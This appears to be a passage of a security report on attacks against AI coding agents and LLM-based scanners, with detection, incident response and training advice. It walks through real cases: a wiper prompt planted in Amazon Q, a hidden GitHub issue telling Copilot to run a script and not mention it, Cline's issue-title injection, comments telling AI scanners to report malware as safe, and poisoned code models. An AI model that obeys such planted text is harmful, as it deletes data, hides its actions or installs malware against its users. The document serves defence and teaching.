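The theorem doesn't cover better training, human review, filters that block a prompt outright or changes to the system's design, so it isn't an argument against CaMeL or FIDES. Nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose model will never follow instructions in untrusted text, but a developer can make certain consequences impossible, for example by giving an agent no access to payment systems so that no injected text can make it send money.

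### Detecting an injection in operation

A security team can look for injections by comparing what an agent does with what the user asked for. *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* is a guide from HOL, which offers a monitoring tool for coding agents. It gives the example of a code-review agent that normally reads source files and posts comments. If that agent reads login keys and then opens an outside connection, the team should stop it, whether the cause is an injection or a fault. The guide recommends starting with alerts that don't block the agent, because developers will soon turn off a monitor that blocks legitimate work.

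Such alerts work best when the request is narrow. If a user tells an agent to "deal with my inbox", almost any action could be part of the job. A false summary may not trigger an alert, because the user asked for a summary.

To investigate an alert, the team needs a log that links each action to the text that preceded it. For every tool call, the log should record the user's request, the documents and tool results in the context along with their sources, the exact inputs to the tool, and any approval.

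Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the month's invoices, and an alert shows that the assistant has emailed a customer's name to an unknown address. The log shows that a new supplier's PDF entered the context just before the assistant searched the customer files. This order of events suggests that the PDF was the cause but doesn't prove it. To test this, an investigator can repeat the request with and without the PDF in an isolated copy of the system. Each version needs several runs because the model's output varies.

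### Responding to a prompt injection

As soon as the team sees the alert, it should suspend the assistant and any scheduled tasks, and save the context and logs. It should then revoke the assistant's access to email, files and other services. An injected agent may have leaked a password or token, or created a sharing link or forwarding rule that keeps working after the agent stops, so the team also has to find and disable these.

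Next, the team should isolate the PDF and remove every copy the assistant could retrieve, including those in mailboxes, shared folders and search indexes. It should also check the assistant's memory, because Greshake and colleagues found that an injection saved there can survive a reset. If the team can't tell which notes the PDF affected, it should restore a version of the memory saved before the PDF first entered the assistant's context.

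Other agents may have read the same text. The team can check access records to see which ones opened the PDF, and should review what each did afterwards. It should also search for other messages from the sender and for similar wording from other sources.

The team can't take back the email, so it may have to tell the customer. Anyone who used the assistant's summaries should check them against the original invoices and confirm any changed bank details by calling the supplier on a known number.

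Before restarting the assistant, the team should remove the ability that let the attack succeed, such as sending email to unknown addresses without approval. It should then test the assistant with reworded versions of the injection.

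## Attacks on coding agents that combine the three, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent can usually do more damage than the bookkeeper's assistant, which could read invoices and send email. The agent reads repositories, installs packages and runs commands with the programmer's access, so an attacker can combine all three attacks in one task. Text in a repository can make the agent install a poisoned package, the package can contain more instructions for the agent, and the attacker can write the text or the package to get past a scanner.

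Requiring the programmer's approval for commands helps only if the agent asks for it. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its coding assistants could run some commands from a malicious file without confirmation. These included `find` and `grep`, which programmers mostly use for searching. The attack worked only if the programmer had a chat open and directed the assistant to the file, but invisible characters could hide the malicious text.

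### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker delivered a prompt injection by poisoning the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that programmers add to the editor VS Code. Version 1.84.0 was released to users with the attacker's prompt in it. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt described the job as cleaning the system and told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts.

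The cause was an overly permissive GitHub token in the project's build system, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to add the code to the repository, and the next release included it automatically. Someone who claimed responsibility said they had submitted a proposed change on July 13 and received administrator credentials. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) repeats that account and dates the release to July 17.

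The code never ran because it contained a syntax error. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that figure doesn't show how many had the poisoned version.

The attacker's mistake, rather than AWS's controls, prevented the damage. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the code poisoning, and a person comparing each release with the changes the team had approved might have stopped it too. If the code had run, the remaining protection would have been a rule that the assistant must ask before deleting anything.

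### A GitHub issue with a hidden request

A month later the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in the opposite order, in which a prompt injection leads to poisoned code. It targeted GitHub's Copilot agent, which can write a fix when a project's maintainer assigns it an issue (a public bug report or request). Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes an issue requesting Spanish and French support for a small web application. The issue also contains text that GitHub's page doesn't display but Copilot reads.

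The hidden text imitates an earlier conversation in which Copilot agreed to run a "security" script and not mention it. The script changes one web address in the project's lock file, so that a dependency with a genuine name comes from the attacker. Adding languages requires a new dependency, so the maintainer expects the lock file to change and probably won't read every address in it. Once the maintainer accepts Copilot's changes and puts the application online, the attacker can send it commands.

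Copilot could contact only approved addresses, but these included the service that hosts files from public GitHub repositories, where anyone can put a script. The lock file gave no protection either, because the attacker had chosen what it recorded. A tool that rejects any address outside the official registry would have caught the change. Showing the maintainer the same text that Copilot receives would have exposed the injection.

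Trail of Bits attacked its own repository and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the chain can work.

### From an issue title to a tampered release

In February 2026, a similar attack chain reached real users of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs by its developers' count. On December 21, 2025, the developers had added an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered each new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run any command on the machine running the job.

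The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw that month. The table follows the route he describes in *Clinejection*.

| Step | Kind of attack | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An issue's title tells the agent to install a helper tool before doing its work | Indirect prompt injection | Giving the agent no way to run commands |
| The agent installs the tool from the attacker's copy of the repository, and an install script runs | Code poisoning | Blocking install scripts and packages fetched from Git |
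| The script pushes genuine files out of a cache and puts altered ones in their place | Code poisoning in the build pipeline | Not using a cache in release jobs |
| The nightly release job loads the altered files, which copy its publishing tokens | Credential theft, by means of the poisoned files | Keeping no long-lived tokens in the job |
| The attacker publishes a release under Cline's name | Code poisoning | Revoking the tokens in time, or requiring a maintainer to approve each release |

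The first control matters most, because an agent that can run any command could have fetched the attacker's code in some other way, even with install scripts blocked. The developers had limited what the job could do on GitHub, so it could not change Cline's source code. But any job in a GitHub repository can write to the cache. The Ultralytics attacker had also used the cache to reach a release 14 months earlier. The tokens for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones.

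In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the agent followed the instructions in the injected title every time. It used Claude Opus 4.5, the model that had resisted attacks best in the Gray Swan competition. It probably helped the attack that the software copied the title straight into the developers' own prompt, and that installing a tool is ordinary work for a coding agent.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He published it on February 9, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. By then someone else had already exploited the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from January 28 whose title copied one of the tests Khan had run in a public repository. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error".

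Cline then tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page did not show the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous email warned Khan that stolen credentials still worked. He passed the warning to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

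On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an install script, which installed OpenClaw, a genuine AI agent that users had not asked for. The release stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, some of which probably came from scanners and registry mirrors instead of programmers.

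SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Still, the evidence for Khan's route is fairly strong. The January issue used his method, and several nightly releases between January 31 and February 3 failed in a way typical of his cache-poisoning tool. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter proving a point, which would explain the harmless script.

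Cline has since removed the issue-reading agent, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials and moved to trusted publishing. It also now tests whether credentials still work after it revokes them. Rizwan concludes that giving such an agent a command line is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Packages that appeal to coding agents

An attacker can also publish a package and wait for agents to choose it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Over seven months the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly for programmers who work with cryptocurrency.

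The packages came in two layers. Bait packages did something useful and contained no malware, but they depended on other packages that stole passwords and wallet files. When npm removed one of the harmful packages on October 7, 2025, the attackers republished its code under a new name the same day and changed the bait to depend on it, while the bait kept its reputation.

The bait packages' documentation was full of boastful claims about how well they worked. Pezo thinks the real targets may have been coding agents looking for a package that fits a task, and gives two examples. An AI agent posted online that a bait package had a function it needed. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading project added a bait package in a change that listed Claude Opus as co-author.

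Two examples can't show that agents fall for such packages more often than people do. The co-author label doesn't show whether Claude or the programmer picked the package. Persuasive documentation contains no instructions to the model, so it is closer to the extra keywords in the résumés than to prompt injection.

PromptMink also used evasion. Its early malware was a small script, which scanners kept catching. In February the attackers packed the script into a program file of about 85 megabytes, and in March they switched to smaller compiled files. Language models can't read compiled files as easily as scripts. As with DevGating, a scanner that checked only the package an agent named would miss the malware.

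TrapDoor, a campaign that began on May 22, 2026, spread malicious packages through three registries at once. According to The Hacker News (2026), it comprised more than 34 packages in over 384 versions and targeted programmers who work on cryptocurrency and AI. The packages stole wallets, cloud credentials and browser data, and some npm packages checked whether stolen AWS and GitHub tokens worked.

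Researchers have also tested more direct ways to steer an agent's choice of package. Many projects include a rule file that gives coding agents standing instructions, and many agents load "skills", which are instruction files for particular tasks. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies malicious skills that make an agent recommend a package the attacker has chosen.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) does the same with rule files. It measures how often the agent's code imports the attacker's package, and how often that code also runs and uses the package. For two of the attacks, both rates ranged from 0% to about a third, depending on the package and the model. Reviewers may give a rule file less attention than code because it looks like documentation, but an agent may treat it as an order.

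### Package names that models invent

Code-writing models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which names a model tends to invent, registers one and waits for someone to install it. It works like the misspelt package names of 2016, except that the model makes the mistake instead of the programmer.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Slashdot reported that 19.7% of the packages in those samples (440,445) did not exist, and 43% of the invented names came up again in repeated queries. Commercial models invented about 5% of their packages and open models nearly 22%, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open models.

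Leading models have improved little on the best results of 2024, but the gap between open and commercial models has closed. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions used invented names, and DeepSeek's open model was within that range. Small models can be far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 63.1% of the packages it recommended for Rust.

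All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers can't register some of these names, because registries reserve or prohibit them. An earlier version of the paper reported 127 names, partly because it counted some correct import statements as mistakes.

Only 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1.1%) were registered within six months, and Churilov confirmed that one of the 25 had contained malware. The contents of most of the others remain unchecked. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented name. If every name were equally common and no answer contained more than one, roughly one answer in 2,700 to 4,200 would include a name that somebody later registered. But an attacker would pick the common names, so this average is a poor estimate of the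 risk to a programmer whose question produces one.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. People registered the published names at about the same rate as unpublished ones, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large effect. At least 23 of the names models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

Package names that a model invents can also spread through copying. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found react-codeshift, a name that seems to blend two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in October 2025 in a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written. People copied the skills, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, in instructions for agents to run a package that nobody had published.

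Eriksen registered the name on January 14 with a placeholder package, and nobody was harmed. New packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but download counts don't show whether the command was run by an agent or by a person who copied it.

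Checking that a package exists would have exposed react-codeshift before January 14 but not after, because the check succeeds once anyone registers the name. A list of packages the team has approved is safer.

The same mistake happens with repository addresses, where it can lead to prompt injection. A GitHub address contains both the owner's name and the project's, but programmers often ask an agent to fetch a project by its name alone. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models invented the owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. An attacker can register an address that models are likely to invent and put instructions for the agent in the repository.

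Spira and colleagues tested this on real coding assistants, making 20 attempts with each set-up. Windsurf fetched the false repository all 20 times and carried out the planted instructions 13 times (65%). Cursor, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched it 7 times and carried out the instructions 5 times (25%). Across all the coding assistants, success rates ranged from 20% to 65%.

Similar attacks on general assistants that install skills succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, with only ten trials each. One of those assistants was OpenClaw, which the tampered Cline release installed. Although OpenClaw is not malware, an unwanted copy gives attackers another agent to target with prompt injection.

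The attacker doesn't need any contact with the victim, and one false repository can catch everyone whose agent makes the same mistake. Users can easily prevent this for any single request by giving the agent the full address. Developers can also make agents look up the project before fetching it, and ask the user if more than one owner has a project of that name.

### Text addressed to AI scanners

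When a package scanner uses a language model, as IntelGuard does, attackers can put text addressed to that model in the code. For example, a comment might tell any AI system to report the package as safe. This is evasion, because the attacker wants a wrong verdict, but the method is prompt injection. A scanner that follows fixed rules is not affected, because it doesn't interpret the comment as language.

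In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported an early attempt, a malware prototype containing text that instructed AI models to find nothing malicious. The text did not fool the models Check Point tested.

On July 29, 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* warned that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based code systems. The report is mainly about ordinary poisoned packages, and it links attacks on axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto to a single North Korean group, according to MeriTalk. SC Media reports that Amazon thinks the growing use of AI scanners may lead attackers to put instructions in malware to make the scanner return a clean result or take some other harmful action. This is a forecast, not evidence that attackers have fooled a scanner in use.

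Check Point's result is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker can revise the text privately until it works. In Gong and colleagues' tests, injections that aimed for a plausible wrong answer also worked better, and "no malware found" is a very plausible answer for a scanner to give.

Adding such text is risky for the attacker. A program has no use for text requesting an AI system's approval, so a simple search for such requests can expose a package whose code might otherwise have passed. Removing comments before the scan also helps, although the text can be in file names or in strings that the program needs. The scanning model should have no tools, and its approval should never override an alarm from a different type of scanner.

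## Teaching people to recognise the attacks, 2025 to 2026

Some attacks on coding agents would have failed if a person had noticed a clue, such as an unfamiliar web address in a lock file. Governments, employers and colleges have begun teaching people about these attacks, but there is little evidence that the teaching works.

### What the Pentagon has to teach

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) requires the Pentagon to add AI to the cybersecurity training that its military and civilian staff must take. The deadline is December 18, 2026, a year after the annual defence authorization act (NDAA) became law. The one-sentence section requires only that the training cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of using AI. It doesn't specify any attacks, so a course could comply by warning about faked voices without mentioning prompt injection.

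Section 1512 of the act requires a security policy for the Pentagon's AI systems that addresses risks including data poisoning and jailbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

As of December 5, 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have announced a revised version of the Cyber Awareness Challenge, its existing course for all staff. The Department of Defense's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) lists highlights of the course's 2026 edition, including new case studies and quiz questions but nothing about AI. An advisory group had voted on those changes in February 2025, before the law existed.

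In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official, announced that AI would become a "fundamental requirement" in training for every cybersecurity role, Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*. That workforce numbers about 240,000, far fewer than section 1515 covers. The Marine Corps has also told all Marines to take a 45-minute AI course by December 31. A spokesman said it covers key concepts, practical uses and responsible use, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026), so it may not discuss attacks.

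Even if the Pentagon meets its deadline, many people will not see the new material soon. In February 2026 the Army cut the Cyber Awareness Challenge from once a year to once every five years. In August, *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026) changed the U.S. Navy's requirement to once every three years for military personnel, though civilians and contractors still take the course annually. A soldier who finished the old course in November 2026 might not have to take the new one until 2031, unless a commander orders it sooner.

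The Army's chief information officer defended cutting the online course requirement by saying that annual training had produced no better security than less burdensome methods. DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026) gives no figures to support this claim.

### What the courses cover

American employers and colleges often describe cybersecurity jobs and courses using the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of tasks, knowledge and skills. The catalogue's AI Security area had only a title and a description until NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. The old description, which CISA still displays, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it and countering its malicious use. The 2025 version changed this to understanding AI systems and using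 them securely, which suits a much wider group of workers but puts less emphasis on attackers.

Courses differ a good deal in which attacks they cover. In May 2026 EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, ran four 90-minute sessions on prompt injection. Participants attacked running university chatbots, though not their own university's, in a controlled lab. They first typed instructions and then hid them in uploaded documents. They then built filters against their own attacks and looked for traces of them in logs. The outline does not list model evasion or poisoned packages.

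Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems* is a broader, self-paced course. One module covers evasion, data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and another includes direct and indirect prompt injection. A related outline from the school adds third-party libraries as a supply-chain risk, which is the closest either comes to covering the npm worms.

College students can get more practice. The US National Security Agency and National Science Foundation have sponsored two programmes of study, one on securing AI (SecureAI) and one on using AI for security (AICyber). Adversarial learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models, is a core subject only in SecureAI. Draft rules in NCAE-C's *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process For Cyber AI Programs of Study* (2024) ask colleges to identify which courses require hands-on lab exercises.

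By July 2026, three colleges had a validated SecureAI programme and ten had a validated AICyber programme, according to NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). Cost may be one reason the numbers are low. In *CyberAI*, Kaza, Taylor and colleagues warn that colleges with limited resources may struggle to offer labs on adversarial testing, and that few teachers know both AI and cybersecurity.

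### Whether developers notice insecure suggestions

None of these course descriptions shows that graduates recognise more attacks. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professionals notice insecure code from a poisoned model, but it did not test a course either.

The researchers recruited 30 developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten developers had a tool that wrote code from a request in English, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Everyone could search the web. Without telling the developers, the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools with the TrojanPuzzle method, so that ordinary terms such as "sql query" triggered insecure suggestions.

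The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, search a database and look up the internet address of a website. The table shows how many left each flaw in their finished code and, in brackets, how many had accepted it from the tool. One developer without a tool failed to complete the encryption task.

| Flaw | Tool that writes code on request | Tool that completes code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
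| Encryption key written into the program | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB, the insecure encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database search open to SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Address lookup that lets an outsider run commands | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The choice of encryption mode is the clearest evidence that the poisoned tool did harm, because developers without AI almost always chose a safe mode. Several had copied a web example that used one. In the database task, nine of the ten developers without AI made the same mistake that the tool suggested, so developers who accepted the suggestion were no worse off.

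The study had no group that used an unpoisoned AI tool. Some of the difference may therefore come from relying on any AI assistant, since ordinary code models also suggest insecure code.

Working in security gave little protection. None of the eight security specialists who used a poisoned tool produced a secure key. With the completion tool, three of the four specialists accepted ECB, while all six of the other developers avoided it. These groups are too small to show that specialists do worse, and the other developers avoided ECB mostly because they copied code from websites, which kept the tool from making suggestions. Many of the specialists already knew about the general dangers, but they said afterwards that they had concentrated on making the code work in the time available.

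Oh and colleagues recommend special training on the limits of AI tools. In a follow-up to their separate online survey, 91.9% of respondents had not heard of poisoning attacks. However, the lab results suggest that knowing about a danger is not enough if developers have no time to check for it. More specific habits may be easier to teach. Some developers corrected insecure suggestions after comparing them with official documentation, and one got safer code by repeatedly asking the tool for it.

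The Pentagon now relies on this kind of checking. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since September 8, 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI changes to functions critical to security or safety. The guidance also requires security testing, which can catch a plain use of ECB even when the reviewer is rushed.

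### What phishing training suggests

The evidence on training is much better for phishing. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees in the training groups saw a lesson if they fell for a message, but most spent a minute or less on it. On average, the training groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained employees' rate. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

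This is strong evidence about short lessons given to all employees, and it fits the Army's claim about its annual course. It is much weaker evidence about a course like EDUCAUSE's, where technical staff spend six hours carrying out attacks and building defences.

The task also differs because a person has to see a phishing email to be persuaded by it, while an indirect prompt injection only has to reach a model, and the user may see nothing unusual. General awareness lessons are therefore unlikely to work better against hidden injections than they did against phishing. Training is more promising for choosing new packages, because programmers do this less often than they open emails and can take a few minutes to check the package's name and owner.

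Neither study asked people to spot a prompt injection or a malicious package. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code came closer, but it measured how carefully people read approval requests and did not compare trained people with untrained ones.

### What people can see and what needs a tool

Training can only help with clues that reach a person. The table separates these from the ones that need software or a deliberate test.

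| Attack | What a person may notice | What needs a tool or test |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Cropped or blurred images, or irrelevant text in an email | Tiny changes to pixels or bytes, and what a disguised program does when it runs |
| Poisoned package | A misspelt name, an unfamiliar owner or a release nobody expected | Code in the release that is missing from the public source |
| Poisoned code model | An insecure suggestion, if the reader knows the flaw | The trigger that produces it |
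| Prompt injection | A sentence addressed to an AI system, or an action nobody requested | Invisible characters and text in parts of a page that the browser does not display |

Anyone can reveal white text on a white page by selecting the whole page or pasting its contents into a plain text editor, but few people would do this with every document.

Pasting text doesn't reveal invisible characters. A computer stores each character as a number, and some numbers stand for characters with no visible shape. A model can still receive these characters as part of its input. A program can list the numbers or remove the characters that a document doesn't need. Finding an invisible character does not prove an attack, because some writing systems and emoji use them to control how the characters on either side join.

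Teaching staff to inspect the exact text a model received is therefore more useful than telling them to read the page more carefully.

### Four incidents to diagnose

The following incidents are invented. For each, the reader can ask what the attacker altered, when the change took effect, and who or what it misled.

1. A hospital's spam filter delivers 40 emails that link to a fake login page. Each ends with a paragraph from the hospital's newsletter, in white letters. An analyst deletes the paragraph from one email and tests it again, and this time the filter blocks it.
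2. A programmer updates a charting package on Monday, and the program that uses it still works. On Wednesday a stranger logs in with a cloud key that was stored on the programmer's laptop. The package's public source code looks clean.
3. A travel company's assistant starts telling customers that a certain hotel has closed, although it is open. This happens only after the assistant has read one guest's review. The review looks normal, but a program finds several hundred invisible characters in it.
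4. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source project. The project's instructions for AI tools recommend a helper package, and the agent installs it. A scanner built on a language model had passed the package, which contains a comment assuring AI reviewers that the code is safe. That night, someone publishes an unknown release from the company's npm account.

| Incident | What the attacker altered | When it took effect | Who or what it misled | First action | Likeliest wrong diagnosis |
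|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evasion | The emails | When the filter scored them | The filter | Isolate the delivered emails and keep their scores | Prompt injection |
| 2. Code poisoning | The package release | On Monday, when its code ran | The programmer and the installer | Disconnect the laptop and pause releases | A leaked or phished password |
| 3. Prompt injection | The review | Whenever the assistant read it | The language model, and then the customers | Suspend the assistant and save its context and logs | A mistake the model made by itself |
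| 4. All three | The project's instructions and the helper package | When the agent read the instructions, the scanner read the package and the package ran | The agent and the scanner | Disconnect the agent's machine and pause publishing | An ordinary poisoned package |

The newsletter paragraph in the first incident works like the good words in the 2005 spam attacks. Its white letters make it look like prompt injection, but it contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would miss it. The analyst's test leaves one other possibility, that the paragraph triggers a backdoor in the filter. A backdoor is unlikely if other harmless text also gets the email through.

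In the second incident, the two-day gap makes the connection with the update hard to see. A team that suspects a leaked password may replace the cloud key but leave the malware on the laptop, where it can copy the new key. Clean source code doesn't rule out the update as the cause, because the release may differ from the source, as it did with xz. The gap can be far longer in attacks on models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) warns that poisoned training data can corrupt a model's behaviour months later.

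The third incident is easy to dismiss because language models often make false statements without any attacker. The team can test the review in the same way as the bookkeeper's PDF, by running the model with and without the review in its context. Decoding the invisible characters should also show whether they contain an instruction.

A team that treats the fourth incident as an ordinary poisoned package will take many of the right steps, such as removing the package and replacing stolen credentials, but will leave the project's instructions in place. The next agent to open the project could then follow them to the attacker's next package, which the scanner may also miss.
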